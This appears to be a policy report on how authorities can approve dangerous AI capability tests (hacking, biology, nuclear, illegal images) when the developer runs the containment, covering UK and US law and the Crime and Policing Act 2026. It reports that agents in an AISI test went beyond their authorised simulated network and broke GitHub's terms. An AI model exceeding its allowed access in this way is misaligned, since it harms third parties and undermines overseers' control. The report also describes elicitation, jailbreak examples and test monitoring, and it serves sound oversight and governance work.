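# Authorising dangerous AI evaluations when the safeguards are in the developer's hands

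## Why these tests need approval and what makes approval hard

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Most evaluations are harmless, such as exam questions and coding tasks. But in a few, the model causes harm or produces something illegal by completing the task. If a test checks whether an image model will make sexual images of children and the model complies, the test has created an illegal image. A test of hacking skill can affect a real company's computers, and a test of weapons knowledge can leave usable instructions on a disk.

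People who run such tests therefore need permission from an authorising body, such as a minister, a regulator, a review committee or a government institute. This body is accountable for its decision, but it often cannot check the protections that keep the test from doing harm, because the model's developer or the developer's contractor runs those protections.

### What the testers do

This work is usually called dangerous-capability evaluation. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno frames the question as what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines a dangerous capability more narrowly, as a model's ability to move an adversary along a path to misuse. Whether harm actually occurs also depends on where the model runs, what the user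 intends and whether a filter screens the output.

Misuse testing checks whether someone could get a model to help with a crime or another serious harm. Much of it is red-teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would to find its weaknesses. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two ways the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, does this. Its experts either work through the known steps of a scenario, such as a specific crime, or start from a broad goal like making a lot of money and see how far the model gets. Red-teamers test a model's safeguards as well as its skills. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release.

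Capability elicitation means getting a model to do the most it can, including things it would normally refuse. Testers rewrite prompts, give the model tools such as a command line, let it try many times and keep the best answer, or train it further on the task. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. AISI also found that agents (models that act over many steps with tools) succeeded up to 25 percent more often when they had a larger computing budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

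A safeguards-off test is a test of a model with its refusals or filters removed or disabled. Models learn to refuse during training. Filters are usually classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs or outputs and block dangerous ones. AISI wants access to a "helpful-only" version of a model, one without the trained refusals, and the ability to turn the other protections on and off.

### What a test misses with the protections on

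The clearest numbers come from a model that the developer Anthropic released in two forms in June 2026. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with the relevant protections removed. Claude Fable 5, the public version, uses the same underlying model but adds classifiers that detect cybersecurity, biology and other topics. When a classifier detects one of these topics, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead.

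Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair includes a test in which the model tries to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, or code that uses the flaw to take control. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. Anthropic did not score Fable 5, saying that its classifiers fire so consistently on cyber tests that its results are nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. On another exploit benchmark, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 episodes, though only after 27 turns on average. A tester with only the public version would probably have estimated the model's ability at about a tenth of its actual level. These are the developer's own figures, and applying the Opus result to Fable is an inference, but the gap is so wide that it would remain even with considerable error in both. In September 2026,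 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model described the same split into two forms.

Outside testers triggered the classifiers even with ordinary exam questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 could answer in its place, and 55.56% when the testing firm Vals AI counted refusals as failures.

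The effect is not always so large. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for automated penetration testing, recorded 6 refusals in 648 runs (0.93%) of its exploit-writing stages. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. When safeguards trigger that rarely, a tester gains little by switching them off, and an authorising body could reasonably ask an applicant to show first that the safeguards interfere with the test.

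There is also an objection of principle in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*: a score taken without classifiers describes a version that the public cannot reach. This is true and may be decisive for someone buying the product, but it matters less for judging danger, because protections can be removed. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what a model could do from what it would do, and criticises Meta's safety tests of Llama 3 on this point. Meta measured how often the model complied with harmful requests, but anyone who has the model can cheaply remove its refusals through further training.

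Even with the safeguards off, a test can establish only a lower bound on a model's ability, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in a published benchmark. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them when it could retry. An authorising body should therefore expect a dangerous test to show some of what a model can do, and should be wary of an applicant who promises proof that it can do no more.

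Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what developers disclose. It found that some had tested a helpful-only model without safety mitigations, while others reported no tests.

### Four kinds of permission

"Approval" can mean several things in law and in practice, and a tester may need more than one of them.

- A defence in criminal law is a rule that a person does not commit an offence, or has an answer to the charge, when certain facts hold. A testing defence covers an authorised tester who does what the test requires, as the United Kingdom's does for illegal images. It protects the tester from conviction. It does not by itself stop an injured third party from suing.
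- A licence is advance permission from a public authority for something the law forbids without one, such as handling certain pathogens. It protects the holder from penalties for unlicensed activity, but usually only while the holder keeps to its conditions, and the authority can normally withdraw it.
- Institutional review is approval by a committee of a university, company, funder or agency. It protects the tester from discipline, from loss of funds and from the charge of having acted alone. No such committee can make lawful what a statute forbids.
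- A contract or consent is permission from whoever owns the model or the computers. It protects the tester from a claim for breach of terms or a closed account. In hacking tests it often does more, since computer-crime laws commonly turn on whether the owner authorised the access.

People can consent only to what they have the right to allow. OpenAI (2026), writing about outside tests of its models' hacking ability, says it plans to review the scope of such tests, requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, and the conditions for stopping. It also describes the "authorization boundary" of one AISI test, in which the agents had permission to attack only a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in that test went beyond this boundary and broke the terms of the code-hosting site GitHub. AISI was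 a trusted partner of the developers, but that did not give it GitHub's permission.

A mandate to evaluate models settles who may test them, but not whether a particular test would break a criminal law. Paskov and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act names three parties that may evaluate general-purpose models: the provider, the EU's AI Office, and independent experts acting for the Office. Government institutes may also have a mandate to evaluate without the power to license tests. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* lists evaluation, research and the exchange of information as the institute's three core functions, and does not include licensing among them. Unless a statute adds to its powers, approval from an institute like this is a form of institutional review.

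### Two sets of safeguards

The word "safeguard" has two meanings in this field. The first is the protections under test, meaning the refusals and classifiers that limit what ordinary users can get from a model. Anthropic's cyber protections, for instance, work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. A safeguards-off test deliberately disables protections like these.

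The other set keeps the test itself from doing harm. It includes containment (technical barriers between the tested model and real systems and people), staff vetting, monitoring of the model during a run, and deletion of dangerous outputs afterwards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists several for a model then in development: isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), and monitors that read the model's written reasoning and trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity.

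When a test switches off the product's safeguards, safety depends entirely on the safeguards around the test. A developer's assurance that its product has excellent safeguards is therefore no evidence that such a test is safe. The remaining safeguards may also have to protect against more. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if testers rely on a version without safety training to stay ahead of attackers, the developer has to keep that version from being stolen.

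A classifier could in principle raise an alarm during a test instead of blocking, but this is of limited use in hacking tests. A classifier that flags 407 episodes out of 410 is reacting to the assigned task, so it would raise an alarm in nearly every run, whether or not the model had acted outside the agreed scope. A monitor for the test has to detect actions outside that scope.

A developer-side safeguard is a protection that the developer or its contractor builds and runs during a test. It is also an unchecked safeguard if the authorising body knows about it only from what the developer says.

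### The approval problem in one case

This report uses one invented example throughout. A developer asks a government institute to approve a two-week test of a new model's hacking ability. The test consists of 2,000 runs on the developer's own servers with the classifiers off. The developer promises to keep the test environment disconnected from all outside networks, allow only vetted staff to take part, use monitoring that halts any run that goes wrong, and delete the outputs at the end.

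All four promises concern the developer's safeguards, and all four are unchecked when the application arrives. If the institute approves the tests and something escapes, the institute will have to explain why it agreed, but the developer holds the model, the servers and the logs. AISI was better placed in its July 2026 tests because it ran them in its own research environment, where its security team could see the traffic and stop the runs.

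Access is the first obstacle for the institute in the invented case. Evaluators have mostly asked for access to the model, such as the helpful-only version and the ability to switch off the classifiers. They could have all of that remotely without seeing the developer's network rules or staff records. Musheno recommends that agencies buying advanced models require audit logs from the developer. That comes closer to the access the institute needs, though the logs would still be the developer's own account.

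Even with full access, the institute would need people who can read a network configuration and judge whether a monitor would catch a capable model. The people who know a new model best work for its developer, and AISI asks for regular technical discussions with them before and during a test. These discussions are sensible, but they mean the institute learns much of what it knows from the applicant.

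Secrecy on the part of both developers and evaluators makes this worse. Developers protect unreleased models as commercial secrets, and the Singapore Consensus warns that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. AISI wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, to protect the tests' integrity, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the prompts for 30 days. An authorising body, however, wants the fullest logs it can get. In the invented case, deleting the outputs as promised lowers the risk of a leak but may also destroy the record of what happened.

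Time is also short. AISI allows one to two weeks for a standard round of tests and several weeks for the deepest, and it notes that evaluators often work under pressure because release is imminent. Its remedy is to design and review the tests before the model arrives, which an authorising body could copy only if the developer disclosed its containment plans equally early. There are also many runs to review. Two thousand runs in two weeks is about 143 a day. After its July tests, AISI took hours and then days to review 122 runs, with software scanning the transcripts and experts reading them. An institute following the developer's test live would, in practice, rely on the developer's own monitor to select the runs it saw.

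## Which permissions a dangerous test needs

The developer in the invented case has asked one government institute for one approval. No general law on AI evaluation settles whether that is enough. It depends on what the model does during the test and whom it affects, because legislators wrote most of the relevant rules for hackers, laboratories and weapons programmes before anyone tested language models. The United Kingdom has a special provision that lets the government authorise testers for illegal images, but tests for other hazards still fall under older law.

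### Breaking into computers

The main American statute on computer intrusion is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Broadly, the Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to go beyond the access one has, and take information or do damage. A victim with a large enough loss can also sue. Authorisation comes from whoever controls the machine. No federal agency issues research permits for breaking into other people's computers, so no agency would inspect the tester's safeguards.

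Researchers have some protection from prosecution, because in 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the Department's definition of such research. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. The guidance does not stop the computer's owner from suing, and it does not bind the states, which have their own computer-crime laws. The Department can also change it.

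An AI hacking evaluation fits that definition badly, because the tester wants to measure the model and the flaws in the target are only a means of doing so. This doesn't matter if the target is a simulated network that the developer built, because the access is authorised anyway. But if an agent got out and broke into a stranger's server, the tester would have to argue that the access was "solely" for testing a flaw in a machine that nobody had planned to look at. Longpre and colleagues widen the definition to cover attempts to draw any forbidden behaviour from an AI system, but that wider definition is not the Department's.

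A tester whose model escapes by accident has a better argument, because the basic offence requires intent, as it also does in Britain. It is unclear how a court would treat someone who knowingly runs an agent that sometimes escapes, but each earlier escape makes it harder to claim that the next one was a surprise.

The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* governs these tests in the United Kingdom. Its stated purpose is to secure computer material against unauthorised access or modification. Access is unauthorised when the person has neither the right to control that access nor consent from someone who does. The Act has no public-interest defence for researchers, so a British tester depends on the owner's consent or on a prosecutor deciding not to bring charges.

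For years, ministers have been considering a defence for researchers under the Computer Misuse Act. The Home Office held six meetings with system owners, police, prosecutors and security companies in 2023. The minister Lord Sharpe told peers that the participants could not agree on whether researchers needed a defence or what counted as legitimate activity, in debates collected in Parallel Parliament's *Computer Systems* (2024). He added that most comparable countries prefer to issue guidance to prosecutors, as the United States does. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 then included the reform in a planned National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*.

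*Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*, a post by the pressure group CyberUp Campaign, still described that bill as "forthcoming" in the summer. A bill with a similar name reached Parliament on 9 June, but it appears to be separate, since Mondaq's *The National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) describes it as dealing with bodies that work for foreign powers. A British tester should therefore plan for the 1990 Act as it stands.

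Even the promised defence would probably not help. Sources briefed on the plans described them to a security news site for The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*:

- The defence would cover only the scanning of systems that face the internet.
- A researcher would have to stop on finding a flaw, without confirming that it was real.
- Only British nationals with an accreditation that about 300 people currently hold could use it.
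- They would have to do the testing personally and could not direct others to do it.

An AI hacking test would fail on nearly every point. The agent exploits the flaws it finds, because that is the ability being tested, and someone who starts 2,000 automated runs is not really testing in person. The plans also take no account of AI agents, according to the sources.

The government worries that criminals would abuse a broad defence, and a speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) warned of a "perverse incentive" that would let malicious people off. The industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have looser rules and that none has reported trouble prosecuting criminals. This is the industry's own account, and a lack of complaints is weak evidence. The dispute matters less for AI testing than for the security industry,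 because even a broad defence would be for people who mean to look for flaws in other people's systems, whereas an AI tester does not want the model to reach those systems at all.

Portugal's 2025 law offers broader protection. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), it exempts good-faith researchers from punishment, sometimes even without the owner's permission, if they act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately and avoid harmful acts such as installing malware. They must also delete any data they obtained no later than ten days after the problem is fixed. These conditions govern researchers' conduct, and no authority seems to examine their precautions beforehand, so any check comes afterwards, if there is a dispute.

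Britain has an official check on testers, but the owner must still consent to the test. In September 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security, published the first documents of a scheme for firms that organisations hire to simulate cyber attacks on them, typically over 8 to 12 weeks. Mondaq's *NCSC Publishes Guidance And Scheme Documents For Cyber Adversary Simulation Scheme* (2026) lists standards for a firm's own network security, staff, methods and reports. These standards give the client some reason to trust the firm it hires. An authorising body for AI tests could ask the developer's contractor to meet similar standards.

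American copyright law adds a smaller problem. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In October 2024 the Librarian refused one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. The Librarian reasoned that researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control of their own platforms, such as the power to close accounts, which an exemption would not remove. The refusal left AI red-teamers without a specific exemption, although an older one for security research may cover some of their work. It did not establish that a cleverly worded prompt breaks copyright law.

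### Why a developer cannot consent for a stranger

A developer can only authorise testing on its own model, accounts and servers, so AISI's partnership with developers did not cover GitHub. Lord Sharpe saw a related difficulty with a statutory defence, which would excuse access to someone's systems without that person's "knowledge and consent". Parliament could enact such a defence, but a developer and a tester can't excuse that access by contract, because the person whose systems are accessed has not signed it.

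The need for outside permission is less obvious when a test takes place within the developer's own business. Developers often rent computers from cloud companies, whose terms may restrict attacks run from their machines or against them. If a contractor runs the test, its equipment may also hold other clients' work. A model that attacks a developer's live systems could reach customers' personal data, and owning the server does not entitle the developer to expose that data. In each case, the tester needs to know who controls the target, because it may not be the party named in the evaluation contract.

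An indemnity from the developer doesn't make an intrusion lawful either. It only commits the developer to paying the tester's costs if a third party sues, though a small evaluator would be unwise to work without one.

Official goodwill does not give testers enough protection. One researcher told The Record that they had admitted to a senior police officer that they had accessed a criminal's network. The officer told them not to worry because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups responded that nobody can insure a business or instruct staff on that basis. A developer is in much the same position if a government institute tells it informally that a test is fine.

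### Biology and chemistry

In biology and chemistry, the rules apply mostly to materials and people, so the permissions a test needs depend on whether it has a laboratory stage.

American institutions that take money from the National Institutes of Health must have a biosafety committee oversee their work with engineered genetic material. The committee looks at containment, such as the type of laboratory and the staff's training. Anyone who keeps a listed dangerous pathogen or toxin, known as a select agent, must register with a federal programme that inspects laboratories and arranges background checks. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts the most dangerous chemicals to small quantities for permitted purposes, including research, and national authorities enforce the limits. All these bodies look at physical safeguards, and some inspect them on site.

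A further approval protects the people taking part. If a study gives volunteers an AI model and measures how they perform, the volunteers are research subjects. US federal rules require approval from an institutional review board (an ethics committee for research on people) when the study has federal funding, and many private sponsors also use such a board. The board checks that participants understand the risks and that those risks are reasonable. Under the same rules, the risks it weighs should not include the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board can therefore follow the rules and approve a study without considering whether its transcripts would help someone make a weapon.

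A text-only test may need none of these permissions. Suppose a developer's staff ask a model 500 questions about growing a virus and have experts score the answers. Nobody handles an organism, buys a controlled chemical or studies a person. The biosafety and select-agent rules do not apply, though export-control law may cover some technical information if it goes to foreigners. If the model is good, its answers could still include a working protocol. This is probably the cheapest and most common kind of dangerous biological test, and often only the developer's own staff must approve it.

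### What a trial with a laboratory stage had to have

The largest published trial of AI help in a laboratory shows how extensive the approvals are. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers.

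The participants worked on five tasks that together modelled reverse genetics, the process of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The core steps were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all of these steps, compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

An authorising body should not read this as proof that the models were harmless. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks after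 the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They caution against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The models also date from mid-2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

The paper describes two bodies that oversaw the trial. The Advarra Institutional Review Board, a commercial ethics board, approved the protocol and every amendment. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the trial, but two funders each had a representative on the board that authorised publication. One of these funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the three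 companies that supplied the models.

Most of the protections were physical or built into the tasks. The laboratory operated at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels of containment. Participants gave written consent and completed safety training, and the researchers excluded anyone who refused to follow the safety rules. The virus was a stand-in, an adeno-associated virus carrying a gene that makes cells glow green. Participants chose their materials from a prepared stock and did the steps as separate tasks, so nobody had to obtain supplies or complete a whole project.

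The researchers also let participants use the models only on study devices and only during study hours, with email and messaging blocked. They blocked these to keep outside help from spoiling the comparison, but doing so would also have made it harder to send dangerous answers elsewhere. An authorising body should look for safeguards that also serve the research in this way, because researchers are likely to maintain controls they need for their own results.

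The models changed during the trial. Participants received GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, as the companies released them, and neither was public when the trial began on 26 June. The trial's tasks limited what a stronger model could lead to. In a test without such limits, permission to use whatever a company releases next would cover abilities that nobody had measured when the authorising body agreed.

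### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear information is the case where merely holding or passing on text can be unlawful. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, "restricted data" covers information about designing, making or using atomic weapons and about producing the nuclear material for them, unless the government has declassified it. The government treats it as "born secret", meaning restricted from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, see the Act as a precedent for classifying private AI research.

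They also point to a constitutional limit. A government ban on publishing research is a prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. In 1979 the government tried to keep privately gathered information secret by suing the magazine *The Progressive* over an article on the hydrogen bomb. It won a temporary order but dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so higher courts never ruled on the question. It is therefore uncertain whether a design that a language model assembled from public sources is restricted data, and few testers would want a court to decide that in their own case.

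If a model produces what looks like a weapon design, a private tester also cannot tell whether it would work, because the information needed to check it is secret. The Department of Energy, which controls access to restricted data, is the body that can judge the design.

From 2024 the US Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration worked with Anthropic to test Claude models' knowledge of nuclear weapons in a classified environment. By August 2025 the partners had built a classifier to separate dangerous nuclear conversations from harmless ones, and Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in early tests. This work partly reversed the usual positions of developer and authority, because the government had the secret knowledge, the cleared staff and the secure setting. It therefore did not have to rely on the developer's word that the most sensitive material was protected. A test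 that uses only textbook physics questions does not need this arrangement.

### Terms of service and the safe-harbour proposal

An outside tester who uses a commercial model also needs the developer's permission under its terms of service. Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers from universities and other organisations, found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Companies had also suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. The group argued that this drives people towards safer topics, such as harmless text attacks instead of tests with images or tools. They based this partly on informal discussions with colleagues, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

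"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed two voluntary commitments in March 2024. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers doing that work. Because criminals might claim to be researchers, the paper suggested that trusted universities or non-profit organisations could decide whose accounts qualify. Alternatively, companies could keep that decision and offer suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

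For a tester who only needs an ordinary account, this would remove a real obstacle. For the most dangerous tests it would do little:

- It would bind only the company that made the promise. A prosecutor could still bring charges, and a third party could still sue.
- It would not make illegal material lawful or replace a licence for a pathogen.
- The authors limited it to publicly released systems, so it would give no right to a model without its safeguards.
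- A university that vouched for a researcher would be vouching for the person, and might know nothing about the containment.

Developers have only partly adopted the idea of a safe harbour. In 2024 OpenAI extended its existing promise to security researchers to cover some academic work on model safety, though the exact scope remained unclear. For more dangerous work, developers tend to rely on private arrangements. For example, Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners, and OpenAI plans to review the scope of outside cyber tests. These arrangements give testers deeper access than a safe harbour would, but they also let developers choose who tests their models, which is the favouritism that Longpre and colleagues wanted to reduce.

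### What the invented case lacks

The two-week hacking test needs permissions concerning computers and software. It involves no biological material, controlled chemicals or nuclear questions, and its vetted staff are running the test rather than taking part as research subjects.

| Part of the test | Who can permit it | Position in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Turning off the model's classifiers | The developer | Settled, since it owns the model |
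| Attacking a simulated network on the developer's servers | The developer | Settled, if it controls every machine involved |
| Using a contractor's or cloud company's equipment | That company | Unknown until the developer lists the equipment |
| Attacking copies of commercial software | Usually the software's owner, through its licence | Unknown, and the licence may restrict security testing |
| Reaching a stranger's system | That system's owner | Missing, and the developer cannot give it |
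| Approval from the institute | The institute | Requested, but it gives no legal protection against the stranger |

Computer-misuse law does not require the developer to ask the institute before attacking its own machines. The institute's approval is still worth having if the institute uses it to examine the safeguards, because no other body on the list would examine them.

The developer does not have permission for the agent to access strangers' systems, and it could not get that permission in advance because it cannot know which systems an escaped agent would reach. The test therefore stays within its permissions only as long as the network is disconnected, and the institute has only the developer's word for that. The institute could begin by asking for a list of every system the test environment can reach and who controls each one. The list will be short if the network is disconnected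 as the developer promised.

The promise to delete all outputs should also be reconsidered. During 2,000 runs, the model might find a real, previously unknown flaw in software that other people use. A law like Portugal's requires researchers to report such a flaw immediately. If the developer deletes its records before anyone checks them, the software's owner may never learn of the flaw.

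## The United Kingdom's power to authorise tests for illegal images

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which took effect on 29 June 2026, lets a Secretary of State (in practice the Home Secretary) authorise testers to check whether AI can produce illegal images, and give them a defence in criminal law. Ministers have to make regulations to create that defence. By November 2026 they appeared not to have published any regulations or opened a consultation, and there was no sign that they had authorised anyone. A developer whose test produces an illegal image therefore seems to have no more protection than before the Act.

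### Why developers could not check their own protections

Making, possessing or distributing sexual images of children is a crime in Britain. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that this includes images made with AI. The law covers them as "pseudo-photographs", which are images made by computer graphics or any other means that appear to be photographs. A developer that asks its model for such an image and gets one has probably committed an offence, even if it only wanted to test the model's safeguards.

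The Home Office published the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) on 12 November to justify the new power. It said that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test for this material, so they cannot identify when their safeguards fail or confirm that a repair has worked.

Testers face the greatest legal risk in the most important tests, those in which the model's protections fail, because a tester who finds such a flaw has also made an illegal image. A refused request produces no image and carries little risk, but English law also punishes attempts, and for intimate images of adults the request itself can be an offence.

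Testers can look for indirect evidence instead. Thorn, an American non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, suggests checking whether a model can make an image of a child and an image of a nude adult. Thorn reasons that a model that can make both can combine them. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports preliminary results that make this test harder to rely on. A team that works with Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, automatically filtered out about 94% of a model's training data for one concept, such as images of children, but the model could still produce a combined image, such as a child wearing glasses. A developer that has cleaned its training data can't safely assume that the ability is gone, and the indirect test doesn't show whether the finished product's filters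 would block a determined user.

The Act also creates an offence that could make testing riskier. It will be a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" includes a program or an online service. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. The UK government says that it targets offenders who optimise models for abuse images and will not criminalise AI developers. The government is probably right about general-purpose models, which nobody made for this purpose. But capability elicitation sometimes includes further training on the task under test, and a tester who trained a model to produce these images might be adapting it in the way the offence describes. If a company commits the offence, a director who consented to it is also guilty.

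The offence has a defence for people who can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A safety tester could try to rely on it, but only after being charged. The tester would also need a defence to any separate charge over the images.

### What sections 111 and 112 allow

Section 111 lets the minister authorise any "persons", without requiring them to be independent of the developer or to have a particular qualification. The memorandum refers to organisations with a legitimate need to test and adds that the minister could authorise someone inside the Home Office or another department. The minister may also authorise developers to test their own models. In a November 2025 debate published by Parallel Parliament, Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the power through the House of Lords, told peers that it could help a technology company find weaknesses in its models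 and design out harmful outputs.

The activity must be "technology testing", which covers work done for either of two purposes:

- investigating whether someone may have made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, for example when examining a model seized from an offender
- testing whether a technology may be used to create such material, which is what a developer would do before releasing a general image model.

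The definition also covers activities "in connection with" a test, which probably include storing the outputs long enough to score them. A repeat test after a repair would fit the second purpose. It is less clear whether a developer could keep the images to train a better filter, since that goes beyond finding out what the model can do. The regulations would need to settle this, because every extra use is a reason to keep illegal material for longer.

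Section 112 lists the offences for which ministers may create a defence. For England and Wales they cover:

- making, distributing or possessing indecent photographs or pseudo-photographs of children, and possessing other prohibited images of them
- making, possessing or supplying an image generator of the kind described above
- possessing a "paedophile manual", meaning advice or guidance about abusing children sexually
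- possessing extreme pornography, or possessing or publishing pornographic images of strangulation or suffocation
- sharing intimate images of adults, and creating or requesting fake ones
- publishing obscene material and sending indecent messages over a public network.

The item on manuals extends the power to some tests of text, so it could matter to a company that only makes chatbots. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own lists, which differ in places. The Northern Irish list, for instance, has no offence concerning intimate images of adults, so the defence might protect a tester in Belfast less than a colleague in London.

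The list of offences in section 112 may already need updating. *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026), by the law firm PCB Byrne, describes pornography offences that took effect on 6 November 2026 and apply to AI images if a reasonable person would think they showed real people. The offences cover strangulation and suffocation, sexual activity between relatives, and sexual activity involving someone who is under 16 or pretending to be. In August, section 112 named the strangulation offence but not the other two. Unless ministers have since added those two, the regulations cannot yet give testers a defence to them.

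Ministers can change the list by regulations. The wording of this power does not limit them to obscene or sexual material, but the Home Office justified it as a way to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images. Adding computer hacking or weapons offences would go well beyond the justification it gave Parliament. Section 111 therefore does not help the developer in the invented case with its two-week hacking test.

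Under section 111 the regulations may also provide for:

- conditions on an authorisation, which ministers can write into the regulations or decide case by case
- changing, suspending or withdrawing an authorisation or its conditions
- enforcing the conditions, including new criminal offences punishable by a fine
- fees that recover the minister's costs.

All of these are optional. The minister's only express duties are to consult the Scottish Ministers and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice on matters within their devolved powers. Parliament must approve the regulations in draft.

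### Why the Home Office left the details to ministers

Under an earlier version of the bill, Parliament would have known more about who would do the testing. Regulations could have authorised either the minister or a person specified in the regulations to test image generators. The Home Office replaced this with a wider power that covers more offences and lets the minister choose testers administratively, without naming them in a public legal instrument.

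The memorandum gives two reasons for letting ministers choose the testers and set the conditions. The conditions are likely to be technical, and AI changes quickly enough that parts of a testing regime will need to change too. The people who need authorisation may also change, and a delay could mean that for a time nobody could lawfully test a new image generator.

These are good reasons for keeping technical details out of an Act, since Parliament would otherwise have to vote each time an encryption standard changed. They are weaker reasons for leaving out a basic rule, such as requiring someone other than the tester to inspect the storage before the tester generates any images. That rule would not go out of date when a new model appeared.

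Individual authorisations do not go through any parliamentary procedure. The Home Office calls choosing a tester and setting its conditions "essentially a contractual or regulatory process" within a framework that Parliament has already approved. Many licensing schemes work this way, and members of Parliament would be poor judges of technical details such as server configuration. But Parliament will vote on the general scheme without necessarily seeing the safety conditions, because the minister may set them later and separately. Section 111 does not require the minister to publish them.

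The Home Office foresaw that a tester might obtain an authorisation and then seriously breach its safety conditions, and listed this in the memorandum as a risk of the scheme. It wrote that other mitigations were being explored, but that the sensitivity of the material and the gravity of the offences might call for a criminal penalty. The Act therefore lets ministers create offences for breaking conditions, with a fine as the maximum penalty.

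A fine could be a light penalty for a large developer, depending on how the regulations treat the defence. If the defence applies only while a tester keeps to its conditions, a serious breach would expose the tester to prosecution for the images themselves, and possibly to prison. If the defence still applies after a breach, a fine would be the tester's maximum penalty under the scheme. Section 111 lets ministers choose either approach. Either penalty is of little use unless somebody discovers the breach.

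### What the Act does about the tester's safeguards

Suppose the invented developer now wants to test an image model and applies to the Home Office with the same four promises: a disconnected test environment, vetted staff, monitoring that can halt a run, and deletion of the outputs. A leak would do immediate harm. The images would be illegal wherever they went, and some might resemble real children. The minister could make every promise a condition, but nothing in sections 111 and 112 requires the minister to verify any of them.

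| Matter | Position under sections 111 and 112 |
|---|---|
| Inspecting the safeguards before authorisation | Not required, and left to the minister |
| Setting safety conditions | Permitted |
| Monitoring the tester during the work | Not mentioned, but conditions could provide for it |
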